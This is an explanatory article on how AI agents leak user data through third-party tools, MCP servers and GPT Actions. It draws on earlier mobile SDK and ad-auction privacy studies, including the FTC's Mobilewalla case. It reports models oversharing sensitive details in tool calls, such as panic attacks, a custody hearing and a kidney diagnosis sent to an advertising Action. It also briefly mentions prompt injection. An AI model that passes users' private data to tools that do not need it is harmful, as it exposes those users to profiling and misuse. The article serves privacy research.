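# Data leakage through third-party tools and plugins used by AI agents

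## How agents use outside tools and what counts as a leak

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. The tools are programs that other people often write and run, such as a calendar service, a map, a mailbox or a shop's order system. Each time the agent uses a tool, it sends some data, much of it from the user. Data leakage through third-party tools occurs when some of this data reaches a company or place that the task did not require or that the user never agreed to. A third party is anyone who receives data, other than the user and the company that runs the agent.

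Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A program that offers tools through this standard is called an MCP server. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) counted 124,267 different servers across 17 online marketplaces in October 2026 and extracted the descriptions of 1,328,233 tools from their code. Both companies and lone developers maintain these servers. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools on different servers for sending email through Gmail, some of which nobody had updated for more than a year. A user who adds an email tool to an agent is therefore also choosing its operator, often one they have never heard of.

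### One appointment, three tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a time next week to see their heart specialist, check how long the drive from home takes, and email the clinic to book the appointment. The agent has a calendar tool, a map tool and an email tool, each from a different company. It makes four tool calls. A tool call is a single request to a tool, containing the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the model fills in.

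| Tool call | What the task needs | What the agent might send | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar: read the week | A start date and an end date | The same | Every entry that week, including a job interview on Tuesday and a custody hearing on Thursday at two |
| Map: driving time | Two points | The home address, plus the full name and address of the heart failure clinic | 35 minutes |
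| Email: write to the clinic | The clinic's email address, the patient's name, a proposed time | All of that, plus a list of symptoms and the reason why Thursday is impossible | Confirmation that the message went out |
| Calendar: add the visit | A block of time and any title | "Heart failure follow-up", with the doctor's name | Confirmation of the new entry |

This user is invented, but the surplus in the third column is realistic. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave everyday tasks to three models from 2024. When scheduling a couples-counselling appointment, all three put the counsellor's full name in the title, though "Appointment" would have been enough. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three mentioned the user's panic attacks. Li and Xu attribute this to the models optimising for finishing the task. A model that passes on everything it has will seldom fail because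 a detail is missing. Newer models may disclose less, but nothing in the way a tool call works requires them to.

Running an agent on one's own computer does not prevent leaks through its tools. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) describes a local agent that looks up the weather at "my doctor's office" and sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather company.

A tool can also receive data besides the arguments. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, along with the user's IP address, device or browser details, time-zone settings and approximate location. If the user has turned on ChatGPT's Memory feature, the app may also receive relevant memories from earlier conversations. Not every app receives all of this data.

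### The four stages of an MCP exchange

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user has open, such as a chat program. It connects to the model, enforces the rules on consent and keeps the full conversation. The clients are connectors that run inside the host, and each communicates with exactly one server. The server offers the tools, and it can be a program on the user's own machine or a remote service. The appointment involves one host, three clients and three servers. Under the design principles on the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

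*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides an exchange between client and server into four stages, the first of which is the start. In older versions of the Model Context Protocol, the two opened a session with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version. The project dropped the handshake in the version it released on July 28 (Model Context Protocol project, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, and a client can send a separate query to find out beforehand what a server supports.

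The client next requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that sets out the fields a call may contain. The host passes these to the model. The schema gives the server's author some influence over what data will leave, because a model can only fill in fields that exist. Li and Xu found that surplus data gets out mainly through free-text fields, such as notes, descriptions and search queries.

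The third stage is the call. The model picks a tool and fills in the fields, the client sends the request, and the server runs its code. In the last stage, the server returns a result and the host adds it to the model's context window, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next words. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

### Plugins, GPT Actions, servers and skills

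The names for these add-ons overlap, and some have changed their meaning. A GPT Action is a custom tool, found only in ChatGPT, through which a GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for some purpose) sends data to an outside web service. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains that the builder supplies a schema describing the service and chooses whether the GPT connects without a login, with a secret key, or through the user's own account. ChatGPT may then send parts of the conversation to that service, according to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, with December 11, 2026 as the standard date for Enterprise customers, and actions do not move automatically to the plugins that replace them.

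An MCP server does much the same job as an Action, but for any agent that supports the protocol.

OpenAI has used "plugin" in two senses. The first ChatGPT plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI phased them out in the spring of 2024, and users could no longer start a conversation with one from March 19, according to the notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes the current kind of plugin as a package that people install in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding agent. It can contain skills, an MCP server, or both.

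A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic developed the format and later released it as an open standard. According to the Agent Skills site, the agent reads only the name and description of each skill at startup, then reads the full instructions when a task matches. The written instructions don't send data to an outside operator by themselves, but they can direct the agent to call an outside tool, and the skill's scripts can do whatever the agent's machine permits.

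Where a tool's code runs matters more for tracing a leak than what the tool is called. With a GPT Action or a remote MCP server, an outside operator receives whatever the agent sends. With a local server or a script inside a skill, the data may stay on the user's machine, and the risk of a leak depends on what the code does with the data and which files it can open.

### What counts as a leak

A leak is a flow of data to a recipient or place that the user's task did not need or the user did not agree to. Either failing is enough. The clinic in the example is a third party, but there is no leak when it receives the patient's name and a proposed time, since the booking depends on them. The map company had no need for the words "heart failure clinic" to work out a driving time from two addresses, so that is a leak, and it would remain one if the company deleted the request a second later. (The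 clinic's street address gives a good deal away too, to anyone who looks it up, but no map can do without a destination.)

This definition is close to what privacy researchers call contextual privacy, which judges a flow of information by its setting. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) list what must be known to judge a flow: who sends the data, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of data it is, and under what conditions it is shared. A postal address is appropriate in a delivery order but not in a product-support request. They also distinguish access from authorisation. A user who lets an agent read their calendar has not given it permission to share the contents with a clinic. Ordinary tool permissions miss this difference because they control whether the agent may use the email tool, not which facts it may put in an email.

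The definition is imprecise. A clinic might well schedule a patient sooner if it knew the symptoms, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the booking needed them. It is also unclear whether clicking to accept terms that few users read counts as agreement.

Yan and colleagues use a more mechanical test, which they ran on 10,655 servers. They count a leak whenever sensitive data can travel through a program to a point that outsiders can observe, such as an output, a log or an outgoing request. A computer can check this without knowing what any user wanted. However, the test finds paths that data could take rather than leaks that happened, and it cannot by itself distinguish a flow the user wanted from one they would have refused.

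### Where data gets out

*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which several agents work together, lists seven channels through which private data can escape: the final answer, messages between agents, call arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and the files that the system produces. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) uses the same list. For a single agent with outside tools, call arguments and tool results matter most, but data can also escape on the tool operator's side.

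Data leaves an agent most obviously through the arguments of a tool call, as the map and email examples showed. The operator may not be the only one who can read them. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can mark a field so that the client copies its value into the header of the web request, where network equipment along the way can read it. The protocol's page on tools advises developers not to do this with passwords, tokens or personal data.

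Results and error messages carry data in the opposite direction, from the server into the model's context and so to whichever company runs the model. A server's code often handles secrets to do its work. If a function accidentally returns one, or fails and produces an error message containing a password, the host application forwards that text like any other result. As Yan and colleagues point out, this can happen without the server's code ever sending anything to an outside address, which makes it easy to miss in a review. The MCP guidance tells clients to pass on errors from running a tool so that the model can correct itself and try again. This advice is sensible, but following it also sends the model any secrets those errors contain.

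Logs keep a copy of the data that passes between an agent and its tools. The same guidance recommends that clients log tool use for audits, and developers add their own logs to find faults. If these logs hold names or keys in plain text, anyone who can get into the machine or the service that collects the logs can read them even after the task is over.

Stored tokens can also leak. A token is a digital key that lets its holder act in an account without the password. The calendar server in the example needs one to open the user's calendar and may well keep it for next time. Anyone who obtains that token can read the calendar without the agent until the token expires or somebody cancels it. The loss can therefore go far beyond what the agent requested, depending on the token's scope, the actions and data it permits.

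The tool's operator may also share the data it receives. Li and Xu describe an operator whose tool works as promised but who keeps the arguments for profiling or resale. A company that runs several tools can combine fragments from separate calls, such as an address from one and a diagnosis from another. OpenAI notes that the provider of a connected app handles the data it receives under its own terms and privacy policy. Neither the user nor the agent can observe what happens after that, so leaks by this route are probably the hardest to measure.

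The remaining exit is a second tool, which receives what the first one returned.

### Why a shared context window matters

In the appointment example, the model copied the custody hearing from a calendar entry into an email to a clinic. No server accessed another, so the separation that MCP's designers intended held throughout. The context window holds the user's messages, the tool descriptions and every result so far, and the model composes each new call from all of it. Unless the host adds its own marking, nothing in that text sets the hearing apart as calendar information.

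Banning such copying would remove most of the agent's usefulness, which comes from carrying facts from one tool to the next. For example, the agent has to pass the clinic's address to the map tool. MCP's guidance relies on the same behaviour. When a server must keep track of a shopping basket between calls, it returns an identifier, which the model includes in the next call. A user would want a way to share the address but not the hearing, and that requires knowing what each is for.

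A tool's safety depends on what else the agent can use in the same session, so nobody can judge it by looking at the tool alone. The Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026) makes this point about a tool that searches a mailbox. That tool can do little damage alongside a calculator, but an agent that can also post to the open web could publish the user's whole correspondence with one more call.

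These leaks can happen without anyone intending harm, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately through prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in outside content, such as a web page, email or calendar invitation, that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the outside text and the user's words are in the same context window, and models cannot reliably tell them apart.

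## Mobile SDKs and ad auctions: how earlier leaks were measured

Smartphone apps raised the problem of third-party code more than a decade before AI agents did. Like an agent's tools, this code often sends a user's data to companies the user never chose. Researchers could not rely on developers to say where the data went, so they built tools to track it. Later, regulators investigated what some of the recipients did with it. The methods apply fairly well to agents, as do some of the findings.

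### Why an SDK has the same access as its app

Most app developers use software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies, for advertising, maps, crash reports or usage statistics. An app that looks like a single product to the user may contain code from many companies.

Android keeps apps apart from one another and protects sensitive data with permissions. An app that wants the phone's location must declare this in advance, and the user can then allow or refuse it. But Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) explain in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* that any third-party code in an app has, by design, access to everything the user has allowed the app to reach. If a user lets a weather app read their location for the forecast, an advertising SDK in the same app can read it too, without a second request. Android also does not check whether an app needs the permissions it asks for.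 Users have to judge that themselves, usually without knowing which SDKs the app contains.

### How an ad auction sends data to the losers

Advertising SDKs also let data reach companies that have no code in the app. Apps and websites sell much of their ad space through real-time bidding, an automatic auction for the chance to show one ad to one person. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Mobilewalla, a data broker that had collected data from these auctions. The FTC's *Complaint* describes how the auctions work.

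When a user opens a screen with an empty ad space, an SDK in the app collects data from the phone and sends it in a bid request to an ad exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction. Advertisers on the exchange read the request and bid for the space, and the winner's ad appears, all within a fraction of a second. The flow of these requests is called the ad bidstream. The bid requests that Mobilewalla received contained the time, the name of the app or website, and the phone's maker and advertising ID, a code that the operating system assigns so that companies can track the device for advertising. If the user had location sharing turned on, the requests also contained the phone's precise location.

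Advertisers need the data to decide what to bid, so the losing bidders receive it too. The FTC wrote on its technology blog that potentially dozens of bidders receive the data in each auction, though only one uses it for an ad. Few if any technical controls stop the others from keeping it. Buyers have also pressed apps and websites to share as much data as possible, because ad space sells for more when bidders know more about the viewer. In a statement published with the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, cited an estimate that these auctions broadcast the average US internet user's activity 747 times a day.

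### Tracking data inside the phone

One way to find a leak is taint tracking, which marks sensitive data at its origin and checks whether the mark reaches the network. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) did this in *TaintDroid* with a modified version of Android.

The system labels data as it comes from a sensitive source. Data from the GPS receiver gets a location label, for example, and data from the address book gets a contacts label. If an app copies the coordinates into a line of text, saves the text to a file and hands the file to another app, the label stays with the data at each step. When labelled data is about to leave the phone, the system records the label, the app responsible and the destination.

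Enck and colleagues used *TaintDroid* to test 30 popular apps, chosen at random from those that used location, camera or microphone data. The system correctly flagged 105 transmissions of labelled data. The researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, which left 68 possible misuses in 20 of the apps. Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Seven collected the phone's device ID, sometimes with the phone number and SIM card serial number. When the team tested apps again in 2012, a similar fraction potentially misused data, according to a later paper on *TaintDroid*.

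The sample was small, and all 30 apps handled sensitive data, so the result does not give a rate for apps in general. Taint tracking is also known to miss secrets that a program reveals without copying them. For instance, a program could send a 1 if the phone is in Paris and a 0 if it isn't. The digit is not computed from the coordinates, so it carries no label. The system also could not tell wanted flows from unwanted ones, so people had to sort the 105 transmissions. Yan and colleagues face the same difficulty with their test of MCP servers.

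### Intercepting traffic and finding ways round permissions

Instead of following data through the phone, researchers can read what comes out of it. Most apps encrypt their traffic, but a researcher who owns the phone can install a certificate that makes the phone trust a monitoring program. The program decrypts each message, records it and passes it on. Reardon and colleagues used this method on a large scale to look for apps that sent data they had no permission to read. They proceeded as follows:

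1. They downloaded 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps from the US Google Play Store.
2. They noted the identifiers and other protected data on each test phone, so that they knew which values to search for.
3. They ran each version on a real phone for ten minutes, while a program tapped and swiped at random, and recorded all the traffic.
4. They decoded the traffic and searched it for the known values. This took some work, since several SDKs disguised what they sent. One scheme encoded the data and then reversed the text.
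5. They kept only the cases in which an app had sent protected data without holding the permission for it.
6. They grouped these cases by type of data and destination, then took apart one app from each group to learn how it had obtained the data.
7. They searched the code of all the other apps for traces of the same technique.

In the sixth step, the destination usually identified the SDK. If many unrelated apps send the same kind of data to the same server, they probably share the code that sends it.

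Two of the SDKs, from the Chinese companies Baidu and Salmonads, got round permissions by sharing data between apps. When an app with the right permission read the phone's IMEI, a serial number that is very hard to change, the SDK saved a copy on the memory card. Other apps containing the same SDK could read that copy, even if the user had refused them permission. To check this, the researchers replaced the number in Salmonads' file with random values and watched the SDK send these to the company. They saw 13 apps obtain the IMEI this way, and 159 contained code that could do it. One of the 13 was Hong Kong Disneyland's official app, which used Baidu's maps.

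The largest finding concerned Unity, whose software many games use. The researchers saw 42 apps use Unity's code to get the phone's network hardware address without permission, and found the same code in 12,408 apps. Five apps collected the hardware address of the Wi-Fi router, which can be used to infer the user's location. Another app read precise locations from the data stored with the user's photos.

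The counts of 42 and 12,408 differ because they come from different methods. Running an app proves that a leak happens, but ten minutes of random tapping will miss many screens, so 42 is a minimum. Searching code covers everything, including parts that never run. Some of the 12,408 apps may also have held the permission, in which case the researchers would not have counted their transmissions as suspicious. The true number of apps that bypassed the permission lies between the two counts.

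Interception has become harder since then because more apps resist it. Many accept only a particular certificate and won't connect through a monitoring program. Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, tested 20 mental health apps at runtime and could decrypt the traffic of only eight. For the other 12, they could see which servers each app contacted but not what it sent.

### Inferring data use from bids

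Intercepting traffic, even perfectly, shows only what reaches the first server. To learn whether a company passes data on or uses it for advertising, researchers have to look for effects elsewhere, such as in ad auction prices. Advertisers pay more for people they know something about, so an experimenter can create several artificial users who differ in one respect, send them all to the same web pages and compare the bids they attract. For example, if a user with a simulated interest in pregnancy consistently attracts higher bids than a user with no simulated interests, information about that interest has probably reached the bidders.

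In *Selling Off Privacy at Auction* (2014), Olejnik, Tran and Castelluccia found that advertisers paid more for users whose browsing history they knew than for new users. Iqbal and colleagues applied this approach to Amazon's smart speakers in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023). They gave artificial users different interests by having them use different voice apps, then recorded what advertisers bid to show them ads on the web. Users who had used the voice apps attracted higher bids than a control user who had not.

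This evidence is indirect, because a higher bid doesn't show which company passed the information on, or in what form. Bids also change with the time of day, the place and the season, so the experimenter needs a control user and many repetitions. But the method needs no access to anyone's servers, which makes it one of the few ways for an outsider to study what happens to data after the first recipient gets it.

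### The Mobilewalla case

Investigators with legal powers can find out more. Mobilewalla, a data broker based in the US state of Georgia, did not deal directly with the people whose data it sold. It bought some of the data from other brokers and collected the rest from ad auctions, where it bid on behalf of clients. According to the FTC's complaint, the company kept the data in the bid requests even when it lost the auction, although the exchanges' terms forbade this.

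Mobilewalla estimated that ad auctions supplied about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020. It collected more than 2 billion different advertising IDs in that time. Many came without a location, but over 273 million came with one in 2019 alone. Mobilewalla kept the data indefinitely and could add phone numbers bought from other brokers, so advertising IDs did little to keep people anonymous. An employee explained in an email that keeping data for a long time made the company better at working out where people lived.

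The FTC also listed how Mobilewalla used the data. It drew virtual boundaries around pregnancy centres and maternity clinics to identify pregnant women for advertisers. It traced nurses between their homes and certain healthcare centres for a client that wanted to recruit them. It tried to track union organisers. For one client it looked up a list of devices and provided thousands of coordinates and the names of the apps they came from, including the gay dating app Grindr. The data had left people's phones so that they could be shown ads, and nobody had asked them about any of these uses.

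Mobilewalla relied on its suppliers to obtain consent for the data it bought. Some suppliers collected data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically checked only three to five apps, once, before signing a contract. When one potential client wanted specific consent from US consumers, a Mobilewalla employee replied that the deal was dead.

The FTC charged the company with five unfair practices: selling sensitive location data, targeting people by sensitive characteristics, collecting data from auctions it had not won, using location data without checking for consent, and keeping it indefinitely. The FTC had never before alleged that collecting auction data for purposes other than the auction was unfair in itself, and its commissioners disagreed about that charge.

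Melissa Holyoak, who voted against the case, argued that the complaint did not show how collecting the data had injured anyone. Mobilewalla had broken its contracts with the exchanges, but in Holyoak's view a breach of contract between businesses is not automatically unfair to consumers. Andrew Ferguson rejected some of the other charges but supported this one, reasoning that the practice exposed people to a substantial risk they could not have avoided, since it happened outside their knowledge and control. In their statements, which appear with the FTC's analysis of the settlement, the two disagree on whether a company does harm by keeping data it should not have, before anyone misuses it. Mobilewalla settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided the question.

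The FTC approved its settlement with Mobilewalla by four votes to one. The *Decision and Order*, issued on January 13, 2025, bars the company from acquiring or keeping consumers' data from ad auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them. It also bans Mobilewalla from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and union offices. The company had 90 days to delete its older location data unless it could show consent or make the data anonymous or non-sensitive, and it had to tell recent customers about this requirement. The order runs until January 2045, or longer if the government takes the company to court for breaking it.

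The order binds only Mobilewalla. Other bidders still receive bid requests in the same way, subject to their contracts with the exchanges. The order's definition of location data also excludes data collected outside the United States and used by federal bodies for national security.

Intercepting a phone's traffic could not have revealed whether a losing bidder deleted bid requests or kept them for years, because the requests looked the same either way. The evidence about Mobilewalla came from the company's own estimates and emails. It was still obtaining location data for millions of devices in early 2022, when news reports about its practices appeared.

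### What apps disclosed in 2026

Stores and regulators rely heavily on what developers write about their own apps. For apps on Apple's devices, developers write three such documents. The privacy policy is a legal text. The privacy label is a short, standardised summary on the app's store page of the kinds of data the app may collect and how it may use them. The privacy manifest, which Apple has required since May 2024, is a file with similar information that Apple's software can check during review. If a developer leaves something out of the manifest, the review may be wrong too.

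In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) compared all three with the actual traffic of apps for the Vision Pro, Apple's mixed-reality headset. Apple does not let software control the headset for testing, so the researchers built a Bluetooth device that acted as a mouse and keyboard, and added hardware to press the physical buttons. A program explored each app for 20 minutes while they recorded the app's traffic. In a trial on 50 apps, the system detected 151 of the 157 violations that people had found by hand.

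Of 324 apps, 188 (58%) sent sensitive data to outside parties without properly disclosing it, and more than 60% of all traffic flows lacked proper disclosure. The most common faults were omissions and errors in policies and labels. Manifests, where they existed, were often incomplete or wrong, and developers' stated reasons for collecting data often differed from the real ones. The 58% covers faults in any of the three documents (policy, label or manifest), so the share of apps with a wrong label could be lower.

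Most of the undisclosed flows came from SDKs. Xiong and colleagues found that SDK makers often describe their data use inadequately, that Apple's categories are ambiguous, and that developers lack good tools for seeing what data each SDK sends. A developer can therefore fill in a label in good faith and still get it wrong, because the label has to cover code that somebody else wrote.

Apps that handle more intimate data did no better. In the summer of 2026, Georgiou and colleagues studied 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching and compared them with their privacy policies rather than with store labels. All but one contained at least one tracking SDK that the policy did not name. Of the 20 apps that the researchers could use fully, 18 failed to disclose at least half of their trackers. Talkie, an AI companion app with more than 10 million downloads, contained 21 trackers and contacted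 eight advertising domains, while its policy named none of them. The researchers warn against treating this as proof of deliberate misconduct, since developers often add SDKs without auditing them or copy standard policy language.

The researchers also typed a distinctive phrase into apps with a chatbot to trace where it went. In the five apps where they could do this and decrypt the traffic, the phrase appeared in messages to the app's own servers. They could not see what those servers did with it. The policies of 14 of the 25 apps state that outside AI providers process user data, but only five name the providers. In the other nine, someone who describes a trauma to the chatbot cannot learn from the policy which company's model will process it.

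In *Bad Diagnosis*, Myers, De Carli and colleagues (2026) examined more than 10,000 medical apps on Google Play. They trained a language model to predict from an app's description which permissions it should need, then compared the predictions with the permissions the app requested. About 69% of the apps requested at least one permission that their stated purpose did not justify. One fitness tracker with over 163 million downloads requested access to call logs and contacts.

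Nearly 93% of the medical apps showed no consent form. Myers and colleagues looked for one by opening each app and capturing the first screen after it loaded. They would have missed forms that appear later, such as when a user creates an account, so the true figure may be lower. Among the apps that did ask for consent, one in 14 collected identifying data beyond what the user had agreed to. This is a much smaller problem than missing consent forms, but it affects the users who had the most reason to think they had been told what the app would collect.

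### Five lessons for AI agents

1. Observe traffic instead of trusting declarations. TaintDroid and the later interception studies found leaks because they recorded what left the device. The equivalent for an agent is a record of the arguments in each tool call and of the connections that a tool's own code makes. A tool's description contains only what its author chose to write.

2. Embedded code inherits access. If the developer of a local MCP server builds in a package from another company, that package can normally read whatever the server can, including any stored tokens. Advertising Actions in GPTs raise a similar problem, because they share a conversation with the tools the user wanted.

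3. Data travels past the first recipient. Finding out where a tool's operator sends it takes indirect evidence, such as bids, or an investigator who can demand a company's records.

4. Merely being asked to bid can be enough to receive data. An agent that requests quotes from five insurers gives all five the customer's details, though the customer will buy from one at most. The safest course is to ask for a rough price first and send the details only to the chosen company.

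5. Labels written by developers are often wrong. Many of the errors are probably honest, so punishing dishonest developers would not remove them. A store that wants accurate labels has to test the software, a problem that also affects the review of voice apps and browser extensions.

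## GPT Actions: what ChatGPT's third-party tools asked for

OpenAI launched the first ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, built them for tasks such as booking flights and ordering food. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and the model decided when to call them.

OpenAI knew this could expose data. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), mentions "significant new risks", and testers who attacked the system found that plugins without safeguards could misuse the information they received. In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner warned that nobody should trust a plugin by default, since its developer could be almost anyone. A security blog post from the same year, also titled *ChatGPT Plugins*, pointed out that ChatGPT might send a plugin too much data and that users needed to see more of what it sent.

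These warnings concerned what plugins could do. Large-scale figures on what such tools requested came after OpenAI had replaced plugins with GPTs and their Actions. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) audited 4,592 Actions downloaded in May 2024, soon after the last plugins disappeared.

### Reading specifications instead of traffic

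Researchers can intercept a phone app's traffic as it leaves the phone, but they can't do this with Actions, because OpenAI's servers send each request straight to the Action's operator. However, every Action has a specification, a schema supplied by the GPT's builder. It lists the web addresses the model may contact and the fields it may fill in, usually with a plain-language description of each field. For instance, the GPT Ultimate Travel Planner has an Action that searches the travel site KAYAK for flights, hotels and cars. An auditor can learn what the model may send to KAYAK by reading the specification, without using the GPT.

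OpenAI offered no way to download every GPT, so Wu and colleagues collected links from 12 unofficial directories and copied a few more by hand from OpenAI's store. They obtained 119,543 GPTs according to the paper's results, or 119,274 according to its introduction and conclusion. About 5,500 of them (4.6%) contained an Action. All percentages of GPTs from here on refer to this smaller group.

The specifications contained 40,261 descriptions of data, which developers wrote in their own words. One developer asked for a location with the words "city, state (Required)", and another used a French phrase meaning the name of the municipality to search for. The researchers had to sort such requests into common types before they could count them.

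The researchers started from the list of data types that Google gives Android developers for their privacy labels. Three people and a language model independently labelled a random sample of 1,000 descriptions, adding new types where none fitted. The three people then settled the disagreements together, without knowing who had proposed which label. This produced 79 types of data.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign a type from the list to every description, using the five most similar descriptions in the labelled sample as examples each time. About 35% of the descriptions fitted no type, so the researchers had another model suggest new types and added 66 after reviewing its suggestions. The final list has 145 types in 24 categories and covers 92% of the descriptions.

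Three reviewers checked the results on another 2,013 descriptions, chosen at random. The model had picked the right type for 91.5% of them and the right category for 92.8%. Many of the errors involved descriptions that were empty or covered several kinds of data at once. In another case, the model classified a setting for shortening web addresses as a web address. An error rate of about 8% makes little difference to the counts for common types, but it could distort those for rare ones. A type found in 0.1% of GPTs appears in only five or six, so a few misread descriptions could double that number or reduce it to zero.

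### What the Actions requested

Half of the Actions requested at least five items of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. The table shows the share of GPTs whose Actions requested some of the main types of data.

| Type of data | Share of GPTs with Actions |
|---|---|
| Search queries | 46.5% |
| Web addresses | 25.6% |
| User interaction data | 20.4% |
| Email addresses | 6.5% |
| API keys | 6.1% |
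| User identifiers | 4.6% |
| Text messages | 4.1% |
| GPS coordinates | 2.3% |
| Access tokens | 2.2% |
| Passwords | 0.7% |
| Medical records | 0.1% |

A search tool needs the search queries counted in the first row, but a query is free text and can include other kinds of data. Li and Xu found that free text was one of the main routes for surplus data, and Wu and colleagues saw several GPTs with Actions that took the user's entire message. If that message mentions an illness, the operator receives health data that the audit counts as a search query. The 0.1% for medical records is therefore weak evidence of how often Actions received health information.

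Wu and colleagues report that 82.9% of Actions came from third parties, meaning developers other than the GPT's builder. The builder is also an outside party to the user. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that builders cannot read people's conversations with their GPTs, so a builder who wants any of that text needs an Action. An Action from another developer adds one more recipient, usually one the user did not choose. Third-party Actions requested 6.03% more data items on average than builders' own, a difference of less than a third of an item for an Action with five.

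The researchers identified third parties by comparing each Action's web domain with that of its GPT, which is standard practice in studies of web tracking. This method can count one developer as two. For example, Wu and colleagues describe Cal AI, the Action in a task manager called Cax TaskPal, as third-party, but their reference list credits the GPT and the Action to developers with nearly identical names. If other builders also hosted their Actions on a separate domain, the true share of third-party Actions is below 82.9%.

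### Passwords and X-rays

Cax TaskPal is also one of the clearest cases of a prohibited request. When the researchers tried it, it asked for a user name and password and passed both to Cal AI. In the chat, it gave OAuth, a common login standard, as the reason. But OAuth exists largely so that apps don't have to ask for passwords. The user logs in on the service's own page, and the service then gives the app a token, so the app normally never handles the password.

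From January 10, 2024, OpenAI prohibited builders from soliciting sensitive identifiers from users, according to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024). Possible penalties included warnings, limits on sharing and exclusion from the GPT Store. Four months later, Wu and colleagues found that 9.1% of GPTs, or about 500, had Actions that requested passwords, keys or other security credentials.

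Most of these requests were for API keys, codes that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. The Action of SerpApi, a search service, requested an API key that was probably SerpApi's own, so the company would have learned nothing new. A key to a different service could give the Action's operator access to the user's account there. The audit doesn't separate these two kinds of request. Requests for passwords, which are more clearly a problem, appeared in 0.7% of GPTs, or around 40.

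Another GPT prompted users to upload chest X-rays to check for signs of pneumonia. Its Action sent the images to an outside server. The researchers could not open the Action's privacy policy page.

Some GPTs contained unnecessary Actions that their builders probably hadn't meant to include. Nearly 2% of GPTs had one called OpenAI Profile, which connected to OpenAI's own models and could request a user's phone number and email address. GPTs already run on those models, so they don't need this connection. The Action was originally an example on the page where people create GPTs, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many builders left it in by mistake. A few GPTs also still contained Swagger Petstore, a demonstration Action for a pet shop. Builders who left it in are unlikely to have studied what their other Actions request.

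### Advertising in a recipe GPT

The researchers give the example of Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggests recipes and diet plans. It had two Actions, Spoonacular for recipes and Adzedek for advertising.

Suppose a user tells Healthy Chef that they have just learned they have kidney disease, are frightened, and have chicken, rice and spinach in the kitchen. The model has both Actions' specifications in its context window. It fills in Spoonacular's fields with the three ingredients and perhaps a low-salt diet. Adzedek's specification has a field for the user's query, so the model copies in the whole message, including the diagnosis and the fear. This message is invented, but when Wu and colleagues tried Healthy Chef, the advertising Action, Adzedek, did collect the entire query, including health details, while Spoonacular received only the ingredients and dietary preferences.

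A low-salt diet also hints at an illness, but the recipe depends on it. Adzedek received information that wasn't needed for any recipe, so that transfer is a leak. The builder might argue that advertising pays for a free GPT and that an advertiser needs to know something about the conversation, but that would only justify sending the words "chicken recipes", not a diagnosis.

No attacker was involved, and the model followed the specifications. The arrangement resembles an advertising SDK inside a phone app, except that an SDK can read whatever the app's permissions allow, while an Action receives only what the model puts in its fields. The model could therefore have prevented this leak by leaving health details out of the advertiser's field. But when a specification requires the full query, following it means sending any health details the query contains.

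Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, requested somewhat less data. When the researchers tried it in a GPT that recommends AI tools, it collected keywords about the conversation, along with the GPT's name and description. AdIntelli appeared in 3.5% of GPTs, or about 190. The only more common Actions from outside developers were webPilot, which reads web pages, and Zapier, which connects to other online services. OpenAI had recently lifted its restrictions on advertising in GPTs.

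### How one Action can connect many GPTs

Wu and colleagues also examined which Actions appeared together. They drew a graph in which each point is an Action, and a line joins two Actions if at least one GPT contains both. The line's weight is the number of such GPTs. For example, AdIntelli and an Action called "Analytics to improve this assistant" appeared together in three GPTs, so their line has a weight of three. An Action's weighted degree is the sum of the weights of all its lines, which roughly measures how often it appeared alongside other Actions.

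webPilot ranked first by this measure, with 93, and AdIntelli second, with 29. webPilot shared GPTs with 63 other Actions and AdIntelli with 12, many of them for shopping or travel. The researchers compared the pairing of advertising with analytics to the web, where sites often load both together to target ads.

Each line marks a place where one operator's data could reach another operator, because all the Actions in a GPT share one context window. Such combinations were still unusual in May 2024. About 91% of GPTs with Actions had only one, and nearly half of the rest used several Actions from a single online service. That leaves roughly 280 GPTs in which data could have passed between different services.

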